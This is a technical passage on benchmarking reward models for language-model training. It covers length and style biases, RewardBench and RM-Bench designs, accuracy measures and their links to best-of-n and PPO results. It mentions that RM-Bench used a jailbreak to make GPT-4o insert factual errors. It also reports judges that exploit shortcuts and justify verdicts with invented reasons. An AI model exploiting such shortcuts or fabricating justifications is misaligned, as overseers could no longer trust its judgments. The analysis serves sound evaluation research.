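A 1.4-billion-parameter model that barely beats guessing on code is unlikely to be better than GPT-4o at checking mathematics. A model that could not tell the two kinds of solution apart would score about 50%, so the model that scored 4.3% separates them almost perfectly but ranks them the wrong way round. The simplest explanation for both extreme scores is that the two models react to the same visible difference in opposite ways.

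### Same problems, different authors

Kim and colleagues tested this directly by keeping the problems and changing who wrote the answers. On the chosen side they used either the human solution or a version rewritten by GPT-4o. On the rejected side they used wrong solutions from base GPT-4, from one of two other models, or from a random member of a mixed pool. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

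| Reward model | Human vs. base GPT-4 | Rewritten vs. base GPT-4 | Human vs. Gemma-2-27B | Rewritten vs. mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST-Pythia-1.4B | 95.1 | 20.2 | 77.9 | 47.5 | 50.6 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 66.9 | 98.4 | 26.6 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8 | 98.1 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 68.9 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9 | 79.3 | 73.7 | 52.2 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 79.9 | 80.0 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 86.1 |

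OASST-Pythia-1.4B's score falls from 95.1 to 20.2 when the chosen solutions change but the problems, wrong solutions and correct results stay the same. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to length bias. Against the mixed pool, where the lengths are similar, the model scores 50.6, which is indistinguishable from guessing given a standard error of about two points. This score also fits the model's results under optimization, where it had the worst γ of all fourteen reward models.

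Length alone does not explain GRM-Gemma-2B's accuracy, which ranges from 26.6% to 98.4%. The model scores rewritten solutions above base GPT-4's almost every time, but it scores Gemma's wrong solutions above both kinds of correct solution in about seven cases out of ten. It seems to rank solutions by author, with polished chat models at the top and base GPT-4 at the bottom. Skywork-Reward shows a milder form of this pattern. Its accuracy against base GPT-4 stays around 98% after the rewriting, but its accuracy against Gemma is below 60%.

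Unlike the other models, the process reward model in the last row has nearly the same accuracy when the chosen solutions change, whichever model wrote the wrong ones. On RewardBench's original pairs, it scores 15 points below OASST-Pythia-1.4B, even though it gave the best results in best-of-64.

*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar reversal on RewardMATH, a benchmark from Kim and colleagues (2024) that sets one rewritten correct solution against nine wrong ones, so guessing gets 10%. The process reward model scored 78.5 on RewardBench's problems and 51.3 on RewardMATH, while ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 98.7 and 20.5. RewardMATH changes both the number of answers and who wrote them, so these figures can't separate the two effects. *AceMath* suggests that the process reward model does worse on RewardBench because human solutions lack reasoning steps.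 Kim and colleagues' results suggest another cause, because adding the steps left the score at 80.0, while replacing base GPT-4's wrong solutions with those of a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B, raised it to 94.6. The difficulty seems to lie in the wrong solutions, some of which may contain errors that are hard to spot.

### Removing the text gap

The simplest remedy is to have a machine rewrite the human solutions. Kim and colleagues gave each one to GPT-4o and asked it to write its own solution step by step. This usually fills in the skipped steps, but the rewritten solution to the problem about 240k still has only two steps and repeats an irrelevant remark about perfect squares from the original. Rewriting only the human solutions also gives them GPT-4o's recognizable style. In the table, GRM-Gemma-2B gains more than 30 points from the rewriting.

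A builder can also match the lengths. After the rewriting, Kim and colleagues still found a considerable difference in length between the chosen solutions and base GPT-4's, but it became small when the wrong solutions came from the mixed pool. Matching the average lengths is not enough, because each pair is scored separately. If the chosen answer is slightly shorter in 90% of pairs and much longer in the other 10%, the averages can be equal while a rule that picks the shorter answer still scores 90%. A better check is to run this length rule on the benchmark. If its accuracy is far from 50% in either direction, length predicts which answer was chosen.

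Correct and incorrect answers of the same length can still differ in style if different models wrote them, so both kinds should come from the same models. For their own benchmark, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected eight solutions per problem from each of eight language models, and every model produced both correct and incorrect solutions. They then drew eight of the 64 solutions at random, had the reward model select one, and checked whether it was correct. They averaged the results over 100 draws.

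Even when chosen and rejected solutions come from the same pool of models, the author remains a partial clue, because stronger models are right more often. In the version of Kim and colleagues' benchmark with three chosen and three rejected solutions per problem, GPT-4o wrote 12.8% of the chosen solutions but only 5.7% of the rejected ones. For DeepSeek-V2 the shares were 5.2% and 11.3%. If we pair chosen and rejected solutions at random in these proportions, a rule that recognized only the author could rank about 61% of pairs correctly. That is much lower than the 90% in the invented benchmark, but still above the 50% expected by chance. To remove the clue completely, the same model has to supply one right and one wrong answer to each prompt.

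### RM-Bench: subtle errors in three styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues built RM-Bench largely in this way. GPT-4o wrote both answers for most of its 1,327 prompts, by a different method in each domain:

- **Mathematics and code (757 prompts).** GPT-4o answered each prompt several times. Known results or unit tests identified one correct and one incorrect answer, and prompts without both dropped out.
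- **Chat (129 prompts).** GPT-4o wrote a correct answer. The researchers then used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to override a model's training, to make it insert factual errors. Human annotators checked both versions.
- **Safety (441 prompts).** For harmless questions that sound alarming, the rejected answer is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote under an overcautious instruction. For harmful requests, the chosen answer is GPT-4o's refusal, and the rejected one comes from an uncensored Llama model.

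Right and wrong solutions can be very similar. Kim and colleagues' version of the benchmark includes the problem of finding the smallest positive integer k that makes 240k a perfect cube. Both solutions factor 240 and then adjust the exponents, but the wrong one raises 2⁴ to 2⁵ instead of 2⁶ and gets 450 instead of 900. To rank this pair correctly, a reward model has to detect that the exponent 5 is not a multiple of 3.

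Liu, Yao and colleagues then varied the style of the answers in a controlled way. GPT-4o's answers are usually detailed and formatted in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting without changing the content, and then summarize the plain version into a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three chosen and three rejected answers. In mathematics, the correct answers average 319 tokens in the concise style, 500 in the plain style and 720 in Markdown, and the incorrect ones average 321, 504 and 720. The lengths match less closely in chat, where the detailed incorrect answers are about 16% longer than the correct ones.

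Comparing every chosen answer with every rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them the chosen answer has the more elaborate style (*easy*), in three the styles are the same (*normal*), and in three the rejected answer is more elaborate (*hard*). A rule that always picks the more elaborate answer, and guesses when the styles are equal, wins all the easy comparisons, half the normal ones and none of the hard ones. Its average is (3 + 1.5 + 0)/9 = 50%, the same as guessing. The opposite rule also gets 50%:

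| Reward model or rule | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more elaborate answer | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always the plainer answer | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 87.2 | 70.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork-Reward had the highest average among the nearly 40 reward models that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested, yet its accuracy fell 42 points between the easy and the hard comparisons. On the hard mathematics comparisons, its accuracy was only 28.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the normal comparisons shows that it can often score the correct answer higher when the styles are equal, but a difference in style frequently outweighs the difference in correctness.

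A rule that always picks the plainer answer would get perfect hard accuracy, as the second row of the table shows, so Liu, Yao and colleagues are too generous in describing hard accuracy as a measure of judging purely by substance. SOLAR's accuracy rises from easy to hard, so part of its 69.4 probably comes from a bias toward plain answers. Hard accuracy is informative only alongside easy accuracy, and a small difference between the two is a better sign than a high value of either.

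Scoring style separately does not necessarily help. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, and Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted one against the other. The correctness scores separated chosen from rejected answers in the safety domain, but the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

*AdaJudge* (2026) and *RIGHTDIFF* both still use the benchmark to evaluate reward models. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, ArmoRM has the highest RewardBench score, 90.4, but gets 67.7 on RM-Bench. Their own 8-billion-parameter judge has the highest RM-Bench score, 76.1, and gets 86.1 on RewardBench. They argue that training a judge only on whether its verdict matches the label encourages it to rely on shortcuts such as length and format, and then to justify its verdicts with plausible but invented reasons. They therefore also reward their judge for naming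 the differences that matter.

### Whether matched pairs resemble a policy's answers

One objection to closely matched pairs is that a policy rarely produces two answers that differ by a single word. In use, a reward model also has to score answers that ramble, stop halfway or miss the question. A benchmark made only of subtle errors would not show whether the model handles those.

The objection is weakest when the same model wrote both answers in a pair. In best-of-n, all the candidates come from one policy, so a reward model never has to compare a textbook solution with a chatbot's. RM-Bench's mathematics and code pairs are more realistic than RewardBench's in this respect, and their errors are ones GPT-4o made on its own. The chat errors are less natural, because a jailbreak produced them. The harmful answers in the safety domain come from a different model, so the high scores there, mostly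 between 80 and 96, may partly reflect which model wrote the answer, as well as the obvious difference between refusing and complying.

Length can be real evidence of quality, which makes the objection harder to answer. If a policy's wrong solutions tend to ramble, a reward model that penalizes long answers will make better choices for that policy, and a benchmark that compares answers of equal length won't measure this advantage. But a cue that is usually right can fail among the highest-scoring answers, as with the references in the bridge example. RM-Bench's hard comparisons help test for this because they include wrong answers presented in an attractive style, which a policy learns to produce when style earns reward.

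Matched pairs should ultimately be judged by whether they predict the results of training. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them using PPO, on tasks in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation with RM-Bench was 0.55 (p = 0.07), against 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. A correlation of 0.55 explains only 30% of the variation, and with four reward models it could be chance, although their abstract calls the relationship strong. They also chose which accuracy to use for each domain, taking hard accuracy for mathematics and safety and normal accuracy for code. In a separate test on chat, reward models with higher hard accuracy produced policies that relied less on length and formatting to win comparisons, as one would hope, but this test also covered only four models.

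Matching has another drawback when all the wrong answers come from one source. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the process reward model's accuracy was 74.7 against Gemma-2-27B's errors and 94.6 against Qwen1.5-7B's, with the same correct solutions each time. Both comparisons are fair in the sense that the source of the correct solution hardly affects the result, yet the same model scores differently on them. A policy can make many kinds of error, and one well-matched wrong answer tests only one of them.

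## What several comparisons per prompt reveal

A benchmark can give each prompt several rejected answers, and sometimes several chosen ones, to cover more than one kind of error. Its designers must then choose how to combine the comparisons into a score, and this choice matters more than it seems.

### Three measures

Take a benchmark with N prompts. For a given prompt, let w be 1 if chosen answer i scores higher than rejected answer j, and 0 if it scores lower or the two tie. The three usual measures are:

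strict accuracy = (1/N) Σ over prompts of the minimum of w over all i and j

average pairwise accuracy = (1/N) Σ over prompts of the mean of w over all i and j

mean reciprocal rank = (1/N) Σ over prompts of 1 / (1 + number of rejected answers with w = 0)

Strict and average pairwise accuracy differ only in that strict accuracy takes the minimum over a prompt's comparisons and average accuracy takes the mean. If the chosen answer wins eight of nine comparisons, the prompt adds 0 to strict accuracy and 0.89 to average accuracy. Mean reciprocal rank applies when there is one chosen answer. In this example that answer ranks second, so the prompt adds 0.5.

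With a single pair per prompt, strict and average pairwise accuracy are the same number. They separate as the number of answers grows, and so do their chance levels. A reward model that scores at random is equally likely to put any answer first, so one chosen answer beats k rejected ones with probability 1/(k + 1):

| Answers per prompt | Strict accuracy | Average pairwise accuracy | Mean reciprocal rank |
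|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chosen, 1 rejected | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1 chosen, 3 rejected | 25% | 50% | 0.52 |
| 1 chosen, 9 rejected | 10% | 50% | 0.29 |
| 3 chosen, 3 rejected | 5% | 50% | – |

A strict accuracy of 40% is therefore poor on pairs and respectable on RewardMATH, with its nine wrong solutions per problem.

### Two models with the same pairwise accuracy

This example compares two hypothetical reward models on a benchmark with one chosen and nine rejected answers per prompt. Model A ranks the chosen answer first on 90% of prompts and last on the other 10%. Model B ranks it first on 10% of prompts and second on the other 90%.

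| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise accuracy | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 90% | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 90% |
| Strict accuracy | 90% | 10% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.91 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.55 |

These models have the same average pairwise accuracy, although B finds the best of the ten answers no more often than a random scorer would. They have the highest and lowest strict accuracy possible for that average. If average pairwise accuracy is a and each prompt has k rejected answers, strict accuracy is at most a and at least 1 − k(1 − a). It is highest when the errors fall on as few prompts as possible and lowest when they are spread over as many as possible. With nine rejected answers, strict accuracy can be anywhere from 10% to 90% when a = 90%, but only from 91% to 99% when a = 99%, so the choice of measure matters most for middling reward models.

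Best-of-n exposes B because selection needs only one overrated answer. Suppose a policy's sample contains the correct answer and some of the nine wrong ones, drawn at random. On the prompts where B makes an error, it selects the correct answer only if the overrated one is missing from the sample:

| Wrong answers in the sample | A selects the correct answer | B selects the correct answer | Random scorer |
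|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 70% | 25% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 10% |

A developer who tested both models on single pairs would see only the first row. The eight wrong answers that B ranks correctly don't help, because best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring answer. If the overrated answers share a feature, like the invented references in the bridge example, reinforcement learning can make the problem worse.

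Strict accuracy is still not the better measure for every purpose. It treats a reward model that ranks one rejected answer above the chosen one the same as a model that ranks all nine above it, so it discards information that could distinguish two weak models. PPO learns from many answers to a prompt, not only the top one, so partly correct rankings have some value there. Mean reciprocal rank is a compromise, in which dropping the chosen answer from first to second place lowers the score by 0.5 and dropping it from ninth to tenth lowers it by about 0.01. None of the three measures accounts for how bad the overrated answer is.

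### Agreement overall and agreement within a prompt

Real judges show how large the gap between an overall figure and success at selection can be. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, which many developers would consider usable. For selection, Landesberg measured *recovery*:

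recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

Recovery was only 21%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, when guessing would get about 25%.

Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got good answers from every model and others got poor ones. The judge's grades reflected this, but that doesn't help anyone choose among four answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's grades and 81% in the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both, the correlation fell to 0.27.

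Ties were the other problem. The judge used only about 20 distinct grades and gave two answers to the same prompt the same grade in 67% of comparisons. When Landesberg instead showed the judge two answers side by side, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. However, 500 of the 7,000 pairs in that test were deliberately easy, and the gains were less reliable in stricter tests with four answers.

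How a benchmark counts ties can determine a judge's score. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges on the work of research agents, programs that search for sources and write reports. The judge scores an agent's original work and a copy with one planted error, and wins if it gives the original a strictly higher score. On planted reasoning errors, Qwen3-32B won 0.0% of the time. A judge that assigned random scores without ties would win half the time, so Qwen3-32B almost certainly gave both versions the same score every time. Counting each tie as half a win would put it near 50%, which better describes a judge that misses the errors but doesn't prefer the flawed copies. Half a win is also the right value for a tied pair in best-of-n with random tie-breaking.

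### Why more answers do not replace more prompts

Nine comparisons on one prompt provide less than nine times the evidence of a single comparison, because they share the prompt and usually the chosen answer. If the reward model underrates that answer, it gets many of the comparisons wrong at once.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two comparisons that share a prompt. A standard formula from survey statistics then gives the number of independent comparisons that k of them are worth:

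k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For model A, ρ is 1 because it wins or loses all nine comparisons on a prompt together, so the nine give only as much information as one. On a benchmark of 500 prompts, A's average pairwise accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 points, the same as with 500 single pairs. Anyone who treated the 4,500 comparisons as independent would report 0.45 points and could mistake a chance difference between two reward models for a real one. Model B is unusual because it never loses more than one comparison per prompt, which makes ρ slightly negative and its standard error only 0.15 points.

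Even a random scorer produces dependent results. A chosen answer beats each of two rejected answers half the time, but it beats both a third of the time, rather than the quarter expected if the results were independent, because a chosen answer that beats one probably has a high score. That makes ρ one third. For the same reason, a random scorer has a strict accuracy of 10% against nine rejected answers, while nine independent coin flips would all come up heads only 0.2% of the time.

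The layout of the answers matters too. For a random scorer, one prompt is worth this many independent pairs:

| Answers per prompt | Comparisons | Worth in independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chosen, 1 rejected | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 chosen, 3 rejected | 3 | 1.8 |
| 1 chosen, 9 rejected | 9 | 2.5 |
| 3 chosen, 3 rejected | 9 | 3.9 |
| 5 answers in a full ranking | 10 | 6.0 |

However many rejected answers are compared with a single chosen one, they measure average pairwise accuracy no more precisely than three independent pairs would. Three chosen and three rejected answers give nine comparisons, as many as one chosen and nine rejected, but those comparisons are less dependent on each other and require four fewer answers. The reason to use nine rejected answers is that they make strict accuracy a harder test, as model B shows.

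A real reward model is also better at some subjects than others, which raises ρ further. If it scores geometry answers poorly, fifty more answers to one geometry problem will give more evidence of that, but won't show how well it scores algebra. The usual way to get reliable error bars is to resample whole prompts with all their answers, recalculate the score each time, and measure how much it varies. Landesberg does this with 1,000 resamples.

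### Ten reward models, each used as the gold standard

So far the argument for several answers rests on invented models and arithmetic. The most direct test is *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, the conference paper subtitled *Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?*, in which Xueru Wen, Jie Lou and colleagues measured how well different kinds of accuracy predict the results of optimization. (Kim and colleagues' paper has almost the same title.)

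Wen and colleagues assembled about 112,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets and trained ten reward models on them, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each model, they swapped the chosen and rejected labels in a different share of the pairs. They then used each model as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. A proxy's accuracy is how often it and the gold model prefer the same answer in a pair.

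For each combination the researchers wanted the policy regret, which they define among all policies within a given KL divergence of the starting policy:

regret = (best gold reward − gold reward of the proxy's policy) / (best gold reward − worst gold reward)

Nobody can compute this, because it requires knowing the best and the worst possible policies. The researchers therefore optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model itself, with identical settings, and calculated the *normalised drop ratio*:

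NDR = (gold reward of the proxy's policy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward of the gold model's policy − gold reward at the start)

A higher NDR is better, despite the name. If the gold reward starts at 0.2 and reaches 1.2 with the gold model but only 0.9 with the proxy, the NDR is (0.9 − 0.2) / (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.7. A value of 0 means that optimizing against the proxy left the gold reward unchanged, and a negative value means that it lowered it. The NDR has the same form as Landesberg's recovery. It is also close to one minus Kim and colleagues' γ, but it compares the two policies at one point rather than over a whole curve.

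The policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the prompts were the 2,733 distinct ones in RewardBench. Best-of-n used 1,280 answers per prompt, so the ten reward models produced 35 million scores in total. PPO ran without a KL penalty.

| Correlation between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman (ranks) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson (values) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall (ordered pairs) | 0.66 | 0.47 |

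So accuracy does help predict how well a policy will perform, more so for best-of-n than for PPO. But proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. When the policies were ranked against each other, the one built on the most accurate proxy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for picking one of the nine proxies at random.

These correlations are less certain than 90 combinations suggest, because they come from only ten reward models, each used in 18 combinations. Comparisons that share a prompt are dependent in the same way. Another experiment in the paper gives some idea of the noise. To study the KL penalty, Wen and colleagues again correlated accuracy with NDR after PPO for the same ten reward models. With a penalty of zero, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 rather than the earlier 0.61, a difference they do not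 comment on. The correlation rose to 0.67 and 0.63 with penalties of 0.05 and 0.1, perhaps because the penalty keeps PPO closer to the region in which the test measured accuracy. However, the most accurate proxy became less likely to give the best policy, with the average reciprocal rank falling from 0.52 to 0.38.

The ten models also differ only in label noise, which is unusual for reward models. The researchers also varied the size of the reward model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and separately the amount of training data. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well when the amount of data varied, possibly because those reward models had very similar accuracies. For publicly available reward models, they compared RewardBench scores with GPT-4o's grades of the best-of-32 answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts. Higher scores generally went with better answers, but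 answer quality again differed widely between reward models of similar accuracy.

### Which answers and which prompts

It seems natural to test a reward model on answers from the policy that it will be used with. Wen and colleagues built test sets from the answers of one language model at a time, and this expectation mostly failed:

| Source of the test answers | Correlation with NDR, best-of-n | Correlation with NDR, PPO |
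|---|---|---|
| The policy itself (Llama-3-8B) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench's original mix of models | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The policy's own answers gave the lowest correlation for best-of-n and the highest for PPO. Redrawing the test answers changes these correlations by about 0.04. The original mix of answers gave the highest correlation for best-of-n, which fits Kim and colleagues' advice to collect answers from many models.

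The quality of the answers had a larger effect than their source. The researchers sorted many answers to each prompt by gold reward, divided them into bins, and drew the chosen answer from one bin and the rejected answer from another. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted NDR best when the chosen answers ranked in the middle and the rejected ones ranked low. For PPO, it predicted NDR best when the chosen answers ranked at the top and the rejected ones in the middle. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further, so it soon writes mostly good answers and the reward model has to distinguish the good from the very good. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. If it is right, a benchmark that pairs good answers with bad ones is of little use for judging the later stages of a PPO run, and no single mix of answers will suit both methods.

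The choice of prompts also matters. The researchers measured accuracy and NDR separately for RewardBench's chat, hard chat, code, mathematics and safety prompts. With best-of-n, NDR on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy in the other four categories. Someone who wants to select mathematical solutions should therefore test on mathematics. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy and NDR on mathematics was only 0.15. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one category can change its answers in another.

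In another test, GPT-4o reworded a growing share of the test prompts or replaced them with new ones in the same category, while the prompts used for optimization stayed the same. As the share grew, the correlation changed little for best-of-n but declined steadily for PPO.

### More answers or more prompts

Wen and colleagues increased the number of answers per prompt from two to five. With two, the correlation between accuracy and NDR was 0.635 for best-of-n and 0.642 for PPO. With five, the best measure reached 0.677 for best-of-n and 0.688 for PPO. The variation between redrawn test sets also shrank, from about 0.04 to 0.03. These gains are modest, and smaller than the unexplained difference between the two PPO results above.

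The best measure was a rank correlation called ξ, which Sourav Chatterjee introduced in 2020. It sorts the answers by gold reward, reads off the ranks that the proxy gives them, and adds up the jumps between neighbors:

ξ = 1 − 3 × (sum of the jumps) / (n² − 1)

With five answers, the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 have four jumps of one, so ξ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5, the highest possible value. The ranks 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 have jumps of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so ξ is −0.25. But the ranks 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 also give 0.5, so a reward model that exactly reverses the correct order gets the highest score too. This did no harm in the experiment, where all ten reward models came from largely the same data, but a public benchmark could not use ξ alone.

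The researchers tried several other measures on the five answers. One was recovery for a sample of five, the share of the possible improvement that the proxy achieves by picking its favorite. Another was a reversed reciprocal rank, based on the gold model's rank for the proxy's favorite answer instead of the proxy's rank for the best answer. This is closer to what best-of-n does, but it requires a full gold ranking, while the usual version needs only one answer marked as chosen. Calibration error, which compares a proxy's implied probabilities with how often it is right, showed no significant relationship with NDR.

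Using five answers per prompt takes more resources than using two, so the researchers held total resources constant in two ways to make the comparison fair.

Scoring an answer takes one run of the reward model, so the total number of answers determines how much compute the benchmark needs. With 5,000 answers, a builder can have 2,500 prompts with two answers each, or 1,000 prompts with five. For the same total, benchmarks with more answers per prompt generally predicted NDR better than those with more prompts, for both best-of-n and PPO. The advantage shrank as the total grew, and the correlation with NDR approached a ceiling beyond about 5,500 answers. More answers per prompt also helped with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy.

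To account for the cost of labeling, this test holds the number of human judgments fixed. Simulated annotators compared two answers at a time, choosing the better one with probability σ(gold difference / 0.5). They were right 73% of the time when the gold difference was 0.5, and 88% when it was 1. A sorting procedure used these comparisons to rank all the answers to a prompt. For the same number of comparisons, more answers per prompt still helped with best-of-n but did not consistently help with PPO.

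Dependence between comparisons partly explains the difference. For a random scorer, a full ranking of five answers is as precise as six independent pairs, so it is clearly better than spreading the same five answers over separate prompts, which would make only two and a half pairs. However, sorting five answers takes about seven comparisons, and the same effort would label seven separate pairs. The two designs are therefore about equally precise for the same labeling effort, before counting the wider range of subjects that seven prompts would cover. Using several answers per prompt has a much greater advantage when labeling takes little effort, as with mathematical results that a program can check, than when people have to rank every answer.

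### From accuracy to overoptimization

To investigate why reward models with similar accuracy lead to such different results, Wen and colleagues worked out what would happen if random noise were the only problem and compared that with their measurements.

They return to the case in which the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent normal noise, with variances s² and v². For two random answers, the difference in gold reward is then normal with variance 2s², and the difference in noise is normal with variance 2v². The proxy ranks the pair wrongly when the noise points the other way and is larger than the gold difference. Adding up this probability over all possible gold differences x gives:

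accuracy = 1 − 2 ∫₀^∞ p(x) Φ(−x / (√2 v)) dx

Here p is the density of the gold difference, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The second quantity is the familiar share of each extra point of proxy score that is real improvement:

d = s² / (s² + v²)

The paper calls d the degree of overoptimization, but unlike γ it is best when it equals 1. Accuracy and d both depend only on the ratio of noise to signal, so each accuracy corresponds to exactly one value of d. Wen and colleagues plotted the relationship numerically and found it close to a straight line. A textbook result on normal variables gives it exactly: d = cos²(π × accuracy). It follows from the same assumptions that best-of-n with the proxy achieves √d of the possible improvement, whatever the value of n:

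| Accuracy | d | Share of the possible improvement (√d) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If this noise model were right, a benchmark would only need to measure accuracy on single pairs. The measured values followed the predicted trend, but with clear outliers. The researchers then looked at two gold models whose proxies had accuracies of roughly 70% to 80%. Gold reward hardly declined as n grew when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's training labels were swapped. The noise model cannot produce such a fall at any accuracy.

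Something other than the amount of noise must therefore differ between the two cases. Wen and colleagues suggest that other forms of Goodhart's law may explain it, but don't identify which. Errors concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, as in *Chasing the Tail*, would produce such a difference. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. Above that threshold, a reward model can still have a low error on its data and produce a policy with large regret, mainly because optimization changes which answers the policy gives.

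Comparing several answers per prompt helps with part of this problem because the test is more likely to include an answer that the reward model overrates. Under strict accuracy, ranking that answer above the correct one makes the whole prompt count as wrong. This doesn't help if the benchmark leaves out that kind of answer, so the choice of answers matters as well as their number.

### Scores across prompts

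Comparisons within a prompt can't test the overall level of that prompt's scores, however many answers are compared. The training loss doesn't determine this level either. If a reward model added ten points to every answer whenever a prompt asked for a poem, its strict accuracy, average pairwise accuracy, mean reciprocal rank and best-of-n selections would all stay the same. But developers also use reward models to filter training data, by scoring answers to thousands of prompts and keeping the highest-scoring ones. With the extra ten points, the filtered data might consist mostly of poems.

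*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proposes testing this use directly. The procedure pools the answers to all prompts, keeps the 30% with the highest reward model scores, and reports the average human rating of those answers. On 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, a random selection averaged 2.83 and the best possible selection averaged 3.73. The selections made by six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

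The researchers then took each score and subtracted the average score that the same reward model gave to twelve other answers to that prompt. This does not change any ranking within a prompt, so results on ordinary benchmarks would stay the same. But the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The level of the scores had evidently carried useful information about which prompts had good answers, even though only three of the six models had been trained on ratings of single answers, which constrain that level.

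A change in training can make a reward model better at ranking pairs of answers but worse at selecting a good answer from a pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained pairs of small reward models that differed only in whether the loss included each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the averages ranked slightly more pairs within a prompt correctly, 76.1% against 75.3%, but the answers it selected from the pool had ratings 0.12 points lower.

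How much this matters depends on the data. Differences between prompts account for about a quarter of the variation in ratings in HelpSteer, but almost none in its successor, HelpSteer2. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on data selected with and without the subtraction and found no difference.

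## Testing benchmark designs in mathematics

Wen and colleagues compared test sets using reward models they had trained themselves, which differed mainly in label noise. Kim's team studied public reward models, whose faults are more varied, in two linked papers on mathematics. In October 2024, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduced RewardMATH, a benchmark that combines machine-written correct solutions with several wrong ones per problem. The 2025 paper that defined γ then varied the parts of this design to find out which matter.

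### One correct solution and nine wrong ones

RewardMATH contains 483 of the 500 problems in MATH500, which is also the source of RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Each problem has one correct solution, which GPT-4o rewrote from the human one, and nine wrong solutions from a pool of language models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, put the pool at 14 models, while Kim and colleagues list 11 in their breakdown for nine wrong solutions. In that breakdown, Mixtral-8x7B wrote the largest share (12.6%) and WizardMath-7B the smallest (4.3%).

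The main score is strict accuracy, where guessing gets 10%. The paper also reports mean reciprocal rank, which gives some credit when the correct answer ranks just below first.

The design removes most of the difference in length and detail between correct and wrong solutions, but writing style can still reveal which solution is correct. GPT-4o wrote every correct solution and only 5.0% of the wrong ones, or 0.45 per problem on average. A rule that recognized GPT-4o's style perfectly, and guessed when several solutions had it, would score at least 77%. None of the reward models discussed below score that high, so they evidently don't fully exploit this difference in style, but a future model could.

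### Rankings that reversed

On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, OASST-Pythia-1.4B scores 95.1 and Beaver-7B-v2.0 scores 60.4. On RewardMATH they score 7.0 and 7.2. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* points out that Beaver-7B-v2.0 now ranks higher, but it got only one more problem right, 35 against 34. The finding that OASST-Pythia-1.4B lost its 35-point lead is more reliable than the change in order.

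Both models also score below the 10% expected from guessing, and GRM-Gemma-2B scores lower still, at 5.0%. The standard error at 10% is about 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result, at least for GRM-Gemma-2B. These models seem to have biases that lead them away from the correct solution. With nine wrong solutions by different authors, at least one usually has more of whatever feature a biased reward model scores highly.

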